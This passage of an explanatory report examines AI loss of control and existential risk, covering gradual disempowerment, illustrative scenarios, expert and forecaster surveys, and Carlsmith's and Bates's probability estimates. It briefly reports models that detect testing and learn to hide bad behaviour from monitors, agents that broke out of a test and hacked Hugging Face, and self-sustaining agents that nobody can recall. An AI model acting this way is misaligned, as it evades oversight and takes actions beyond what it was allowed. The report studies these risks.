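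The reply is that AI abilities are improving quickly and monitoring may get harder as they do. According to the February report, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models can now often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. When developers penalise bad behaviour, models sometimes learn to hide it from the monitor instead of stopping.

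This is a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone, but it doesn't show that monitoring will fail. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. The experiments show some of the steps under artificial conditions. The last step, in which people cannot regain control despite having every reason to fight back, has the least evidence.

### The passive route

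People could also lose control to AI systems that never resist them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes it as AI systems slowly gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. It could happen as follows:

1. An organisation hands a task to AI because the AI is cheaper or better at it, and competitors have to follow.
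2. The AI is usually right, so people check its work less often.
3. People lose the skills they would need to do the work themselves, and organisations stop training replacements.
4. AI systems take over larger decisions, such as what to produce, whom to lend to and which policies to adopt.
5. Society comes to depend on these systems so heavily that taking the decisions back would be ruinous, or nobody has the power to do it.

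Ordinary incentives are enough for the first step, in which people delegate important choices to AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as reasons they would do this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites small-scale evidence for the second and third steps. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

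The obvious objection is that delegation is reversible. People already leave decisions to doctors, autopilots and central banks without losing control of civilisation, because they can replace any of these. If an AI system does what it is told, people can tell it to stop. A 6% loss of skill in one medical task is also weak evidence that people will lose the ability to govern themselves, and the February report calls the idea that such losses could add up across society highly speculative.

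But even if every organisation can switch off its own AI, competition may prevent it from doing so while its rivals keep theirs running. The playbook's scenario of a runaway network of automated companies, which comes from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, is an example. Humanity has to agree on when and how to shut the network down, and even the best outcome brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Shutdown is still possible but extremely costly, which is enough to meet the February report's definition.

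Dependence alone doesn't amount to loss of control. Modern societies depend on electricity and could not give it up without mass deaths, but electricity doesn't govern them, because it doesn't choose anything. The passive route requires people to depend on systems that make the important choices, and every means of changing those systems, including elections, courts and competing suppliers, to stop working. The objection is therefore strong against claims that disempowerment is already under way, but weaker against the claim that it could happen once AI can do most work.

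The two routes can combine. A system with unintended goals would have less need to fight for power if people had already handed it over, and people who no longer understood their own infrastructure would find it harder to resist a hostile system.

If control is lost by the passive route, it may be hard to tell when. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older idea of a single threshold with approaches that treat loss of control as a matter of degree, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Such a scale could help governments respond early, as long as nobody mistakes the lowest levels for the loss of civilisation.

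### An attack that people order

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus, and the system does exactly what the group asks. This is misuse, not loss of control, even if the virus kills everyone. The terrorists control the system even though the public doesn't, so it is not "outside of anyone's control". It is not loss of control under the Singapore wording either, since terrorists are human.

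The answer changes if the group releases an agent that can keep itself running and that nobody can recall. The 2026 Singapore Consensus explicitly includes loss of control that begins when people deliberately release an AI system. It mentions existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and reports fears that AI systems could become something like invasive species on the internet. Such an agent might be beyond anyone's control for years while doing little damage, as some computer worms have been, and that would not amount to losing control of civilisation.

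### An agent that breaks out and is stopped

OpenAI eventually contained the agents that broke out of its test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. During the attack the agents did things nobody had authorised, so it would probably be loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's code. It would not be under the Singapore and February 2026 definitions, because people had a way to regain control and used it.

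The attack was also much smaller in scale than a loss of civilisation. The agents got into one company's systems and did not take over the food supply, the power grid or a government. They did not persist once people intervened, and society could recover from the damage without rebuilding any institutions.

A similar break-in would be far more serious if copies of the agents kept running on computers nobody could trace, and more serious still if those computers ran essential services. Stix and colleagues suggest that some contained failures may be early warnings of larger ones. How much anyone can infer from small incidents is a separate question.

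### A benevolent system that nobody can switch off

Neither the Singapore definition nor the February 2026 definition requires loss of control to have a bad outcome. An AI system that ran the world economy well, kept everyone healthy and provided for, and prevented anyone from shutting it down would meet both, because it would operate outside human control and people could not regain control.

People disagree about whether losing control to AI would be a harm in itself. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish two views. The more common view is that loss of control is a dangerous condition that may lead to harm, such as deaths or economic collapse. The other is that it is a harm in itself, whatever happens next.

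Someone who holds the first view still has reason to worry about the benevolent system. People who can't correct it are safe only if it stays benevolent, copes with new circumstances, and keeps up with changes in what people want. They would also have needed to be sure of all this before giving up the ability to switch it off. A good outcome so far doesn't guarantee that these conditions will continue to hold.

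### Officials who cannot disagree

Suppose a finance minister signs every budget an AI system proposes. She still has the final say by law, but whether she is in control depends on what "control" means. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), work on AI loss of control often doesn't define the term.

Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering that treats control as a loop. A controller receives information about a process through sensors, compares it with a model of how the process works, and acts on the process through actuators. Control can fail at any point in the loop.

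A minister might approve every budget that an AI system prepares for her. She has lost control if all her information comes from the system she is supposed to supervise, if neither she nor her staff understand the budgets well enough to spot a mistake, or if rejecting one would stop pensions and salaries because no other office can prepare a replacement. But if she could reject a budget and get a workable alternative, she may be approving them all only because they are good.

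The difference is hard to see from outside, because she signs in both cases. Organisations can test for it by planting errors and checking whether staff notice and correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills" as one proposal for detecting over-reliance. A more demanding test would be to run the ministry without the system for a month.

If only one official were in this position, humanity would not have lost control, because voters or colleagues could replace the system. But if every ministry, company and court were in the same position, there might be nobody left who could do so.

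### How loss of control relates to existential risk

A loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe, and AI could cause an existential catastrophe while someone still controls it.

| | AI systems end up outside human control for good | AI systems stay under someone's control |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | A system with unintended goals kills everyone | A group uses an obedient AI to make a virus that kills everyone |
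| People survive | AI systems run a world that people can't change, for better or worse | A dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever |

The dictator's rule would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, although nobody would have lost control to a machine. An asteroid could cause human extinction without AI. Conversely, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not cause extinction. The result could range from a dystopia to humanity's complete marginalisation, and it would last indefinitely.

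The table leaves out temporary loss of control, which could be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if people recovered.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and accept that people could prosper after permanent disempowerment. They count all three as existential, which is broader than Bostrom's definitions.

These distinctions can change a probability a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI, that half of these cases end in extinction, and that there is a separate 2% chance that people use obedient AI to kill everyone. The chance of extinction from AI is then 12%. The chance of an existential catastrophe from these causes is between 12% and 22%, depending on how many of the futures in which people survive without control count as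 catastrophes.

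## What experts and forecasters say the probability is

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people for their estimates. Surveys differ in their respondents and in the event they cover, and either difference can change the estimate severalfold.

### The LEAP forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. It also surveys superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments.

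In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

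| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who accepted the median expert forecast for both scenarios, and thought the scenarios equally likely, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The forecast risk is five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

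Hubinger is much more pessimistic than this panel. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave a 5% chance of a much less deadly event by 2050.

The same forecasters thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. A single airliner crash could meet this threshold, so the answers are little evidence about whether civilisation will survive. But the 70% figure shows that superforecasters don't dismiss harm from AI in general.

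The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The dispute is partly about which deaths to attribute to AI. If generals started a nuclear war on the advice of an AI system, some people would attribute the deaths to AI and others to nuclear weapons.

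### The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration

LEAP's 10% threshold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger and colleagues described the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

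The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Both groups' estimates were at least four times higher for catastrophe than for extinction, so the probability depends heavily on which event forecasters are asked about.

Months of argument hardly brought the two sides closer. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

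In the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the concerned group gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. The sceptics gave a median of 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, and neither group had moved much towards the other.

One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. If they are right, people could watch AI develop for years and still disagree almost as much as before.

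The discussion did help to locate the disagreement. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, in the form of extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics thought that disaster would take much longer to arrive, and many of them wanted stronger evidence before accepting a high probability of something that had never happened.

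### How the forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

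The institute checked this and three other measures of AI progress in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

This is a reason to revise the superforecasters' low estimates upwards, but it's hard to say by how much. If their 0.38% rested entirely on expecting slow progress, and rapid progress multiplied the risk of extinction by five, as it does for the catastrophe in LEAP, their estimate would rise to about 2%, still below the experts' 3%. Someone can also be wrong about how fast AI improves but right that people will keep it under control. The institute found little connection between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views about extinction.

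### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), most questions have stayed the same, so people can compare the rounds.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question, which set no deadline, asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

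AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in 2023, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

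The median doubled in little over a year, but opinion probably changed much less than that. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. A small change in opinion can move the median a lot because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. If 49% of a sample answers 10% or more and most of the others answer 5%, the median is 5%. If two in every hundred people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

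About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't answer, and those who did may not be typical. Sandkühler and colleagues reported that the team checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Within any group, though, people who worry about AI might still be more likely to reply. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

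Some critics object to the survey questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who fear an AI apocalypse (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underestimate how robust it is. Her reply is fairly convincing about the sampling, but good sampling can't correct for how a question is framed.

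### Why the mean is three times the median

In the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median. To see how this can happen, suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 70%. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162%, so the mean is 16.2%.

The three highest answers contribute 135 of the 162 points. An answer can't be more than 5 points below the median, because no probability is below zero, but it can be 95 points above it. A few very worried people can therefore raise the mean much more than a few completely unworried people can lower it. If the six lowest answers in the example were all 0%, the median would be 0% and the mean would still be 14.5%.

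The real sample was just as lopsided. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in twenty gave 70% or more. The typical researcher put the risk at 5%, while the average across researchers was 16%. Both are accurate summaries of the answers. The choice between them matters for decisions, and it depends on how much weight the extreme answers deserve.

Many researchers take both very good and very bad outcomes from AI seriously. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of those in the 2023 survey who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

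### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, different researchers received different versions of the extinction question. The general version, with a median of 5%, covered extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Another version covered only outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and it had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The general version includes every case in the narrower one, so the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

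Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will reach human level. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio. If researchers are this inconsistent about their own field, their probabilities of extinction are likely to be at least as unreliable.

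A University College London survey seems to give a very different picture of what researchers believe. It asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Tech Brew (2025) reported that the survey took place in the summer of 2024 and that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks, while 9% saw more risks than benefits.

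These results are compatible with a median of 10%. The London survey asked for a single greatest worry, and someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation may still worry more about fake news, which already exists. AI Impacts' own respondents ranked their concerns similarly. In 2024, 83% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

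Other surveys don't ask for a probability. In a poll of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). These answers don't translate into probabilities, because people can call something very plausible at 5% or at 50%.

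People citing estimates in public debate can also leave out part of the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told an American television programme that the median view among researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" (TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026)). The researchers' 10% also covered futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose power. Their estimate for extinction alone must be lower unless they think that a survivable loss of power is almost impossible.

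### Who gets asked

People who come forward to talk about AI risk tend to be more worried than those researchers contact at random. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on the subject at Harvard, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, roughly three times the mean among researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience, and also mentions other differences, including a change to the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

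The same caution applies to interviews with people inside the AI companies. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The interviewees' views are worth hearing because they know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but those views can't be treated as representative of the industry.

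In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability at 60–80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. Another group said too little is known to make an estimate (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). Surveys that report only the numbers leave out this last group and make experts look more willing to estimate the risk than they are.

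### Which questions count a bloodless loss of control

If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, this would meet the AI Impacts and Nordic surveys' definitions of a catastrophe, at least if people ended up powerless enough. It would not meet LEAP's, because nobody would have died. An engineered plague that killed a billion people and left the survivors in charge would meet only LEAP's definition.

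Surveys with short time horizons often use a much lower threshold. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered various AI risks over five years and, for each risk, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that a panel of more than 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

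| Source | Event | Deadline | Answer | Does a loss of control without deaths count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% | No |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% (medians) | No |
| 2023 collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% (medians) | Only if civilisation collapsed |
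| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow progress 2%, rapid 10% (medians) | No |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Yes, if severe and permanent |
| Svenska Dagbladet, 2026 | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% | Yes, if severe and permanent |
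| MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% without more safeguards | Only if it cost enough |

The figure of 10% appears four times in the table, each time for a different event, so these answers don't confirm one another. Anyone who saw a 10% chance of a million deaths within five years should give a much lower figure for extinction over the same period.

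A few surveys cover loss of control directly. In one, 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years" (Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). It's hard to know how alarming this is, because some respondents may have had in mind brief losses of control, like the one in July 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face were outside their developer's control for a few days.

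### What language models answer

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and repeated every query five times. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a mean answer of 10.2% and a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers varied less among the models (standard deviation 4.6 percentage points) than among the researchers surveyed in 2023 (23.0 points). The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

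If 241 people had studied the question separately and reached nearly the same answer, that would be impressive. But the models learned from much of the same text, which includes the published surveys. Statisticians can work out how much such overlap matters. If n estimates have equally large errors, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, then averaging them is as good as averaging

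n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9 they are worth little more than one. The true correlation is unknown, and the narrow spread doesn't reveal it, because a mistake that all the models share moves every answer by the same amount.

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training companies use to shape the models' behaviour. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of cases. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models but no higher, although AI had become much more capable. This is what one would expect if the estimates were converging on a widely published number.

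Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as pure repetition. The most expensive models, which are usually the most capable, gave higher estimates than the cheapest. A typical model priced at $16 per million input tokens (the units of text that models process) gave an estimate of about 13%, compared with 7% for one priced at $0.03. When he let models reason for longer, their best estimates hardly moved, but the upper ends of their intervals rose. Both results could come from a better understanding of the risk, but they could also come from better recall of what AI safety researchers have written.

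On balance, the models' agreement is very weak evidence about the risk. It mainly shows which number is most common in their training text. People who consult chatbots may conclude that experts agree on 10%. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give similar answers.

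## Probabilities built from scenarios, and whether to trust them

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by splitting it into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. Others can then see how the forecaster reached the overall probability and find the step they disagree with, which they can't do if they are given only a single number. The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

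### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe in roughly Ord's sense. He focused on systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power.

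| Step, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier steps hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
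| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on every earlier step having come true. Carlsmith's 40% for humanity losing power applies to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His estimate for the world as it was in 2021 is the 5.4% in the last column.

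Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He allowed a 20% chance that incentives would be weak, because companies might get most of what they want from collections of specialised programs that don't plan. He found it hard to judge how difficult it would be to build safe systems. A dangerous system might get deployed by pretending to be safe, but only some systems would have a reason to pretend, and developers would be watching for it. Competition could also lead careless companies to deploy systems they had doubts about. He thought people might still recover control after a disaster that caused $1 trillion in damage, since that is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

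Small changes to the probabilities of the steps greatly change the result. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of a step like the third is 40% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the steps, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

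In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He left the six original figures in place, so readers can't tell which step he changed his mind about.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step in an argument tends to make their overall estimate too low. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a true probability of 99%. The whole chain has a probability of about 90%, but someone who never goes above 90% for any step will get about 35% at most. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

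Carlsmith discusses this problem and two others. One is that people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, that would suggest that controlling them was harder than expected, so the probabilities of the later steps should be higher. The other is that the conclusion can come true by another route, which makes the product a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for such routes.

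He replies that short arguments have the opposite fault, because they hide how many things have to go wrong. Some outcomes do require many conditions. He also tried a version with three steps: 65% that people would be able to build the systems, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his first answer. But he already knew that answer when he chose the new figures, and he admitted that the exercise did little to rule out bias. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be a better test.

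The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims closely related to Carlsmith's, but separates the claim that AI systems will have the wrong goals from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. It adds the condition that some systems know they are AI and can tell training from deployment.

Some biases could raise the estimate. Carlsmith suspected that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong in ways their authors never considered. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

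### Bates's 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates (2022) argued that people who use chains like Carlsmith's overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each step is. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. The estimates were conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and excluded cases where people deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task.

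Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran a simulation:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first step at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other steps, usually landing on different respondents.
3. Multiply the six answers to get the risk in one possible world.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

In about half of these simulated worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%. (To find the geometric mean of n numbers, multiply them together and take the nth root.)

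Low answers have a strong effect because later steps can't make up for them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. The average number of civilisations across the possibilities may be high even if there is a good chance that ours is the only one.

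Bates admitted that the method breaks down if answers to different steps are correlated. Suppose a chain has two steps, and half the respondents say 90% to both while the other half say 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% for the first group and 1% for the second, an average of 41%. If the simulation mixes answers from different people, the average falls to 25%. Someone who thinks AI is hard to make safe may well also think it is hard to contain, so the simulation probably loses some of this correlation.

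The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginal experts were more worried, and their average answers multiplied to 29.6%. Most of the difference came from the chance that a misbehaving AI with dangerous powers would disempower humanity, which they put at 76%, compared with 57% among all respondents. Better evidence about whether such an AI could be contained would therefore do more to settle this disagreement than better evidence about the other steps.

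### Why a single decision depends on the mean

Suppose a government thinks there are even odds that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%. The geometric mean of these figures is 1.4%, but the chance of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.05%

This is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Expected value depends on nothing else about the spread. If a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and the possible risks p₁ and p₂ have weights w₁ and w₂, the expected loss is

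w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂) × L

and the expression in brackets is the arithmetic mean.

Using the geometric mean can lead to the wrong choice. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, half with a 0.1% risk of being destroyed and half with a 20% risk. None knows which risk it has. If they do nothing, about 100 will be destroyed. Suppose each could remove its risk by giving up 5% of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Together they would give up the equivalent of 50 civilisations and save about 100. But if they acted on the geometric mean of the two risks, they would all refuse, because that mean is 1.4%, which is less than 5%.

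Bates drew the answers independently, so the average risk across the simulated worlds should be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%. Bates describes it as perhaps around 15%. Either figure is roughly ten times the geometric mean of 1.6%, so the simulation doesn't show that governments should act as if the risk were 1.6%.

Medians can mislead in the same way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% and the mean about 16%. Someone who gave every researcher's answer equal weight and had one decision to make should have used 16%. If there are good reasons to trust the extreme answers less, it's better to give them less weight and take the weighted mean, because the median ignores how high the high answers are.

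The spread does matter if people can learn more before they act. In the example, a government that could find out which risk it faced would pay only in the 20% case, and its expected cost would fall from 5% of the loss to 2.55%. Bates similarly recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk also matters if the danger comes more than once. With even odds that the risk is 0.1% or 20% in every round, the chance of surviving ten rounds is 55%. With a known risk of 10.05% in every round, the average of those two, it is 35%.

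### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carlsmith and Bates both estimated the probability of one kind of disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are more concerned about disasters that nobody has thought of. They think this problem goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because with advanced AI people can't even list all the possible events.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would start again. Over time, people would imagine more of the possible events and have estimates for some of them before they happened.

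American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time t are

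X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the random number of events up to that time and each Z is the loss from one event. If events arrive at a steady rate and their sizes don't depend on that rate, the expected total is the number of events per year, times the number of years, times the average loss.

Suppose that AI accidents of a familiar kind happen once every five years and cost $10 billion on average. The expected loss over ten years is $20 billion. Then someone writes a scenario about an accident that has never happened, and underwriters estimate that it has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 trillion. It adds $100 billion to the expected loss over ten years, five times as much as the familiar accidents. An analyst who used only past accidents would have left it out. Carpenter and colleagues call this tendency to infer future risks only from past experience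 the Lucretius problem.

They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may start to find it likely. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable, even if it makes the story more convincing. Underwriters could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as uncover neglected dangers.

But an underwriter pricing the bomb in Atlanta knows what explosives and caesium do. Nobody knows as much about how a superintelligent system would behave, so the probability in an AI scenario would still be a judgement. The proposal would make such judgements more careful and cover more kinds of disaster, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that it can't remove the deeper uncertainty.

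### When small incidents say something about large ones

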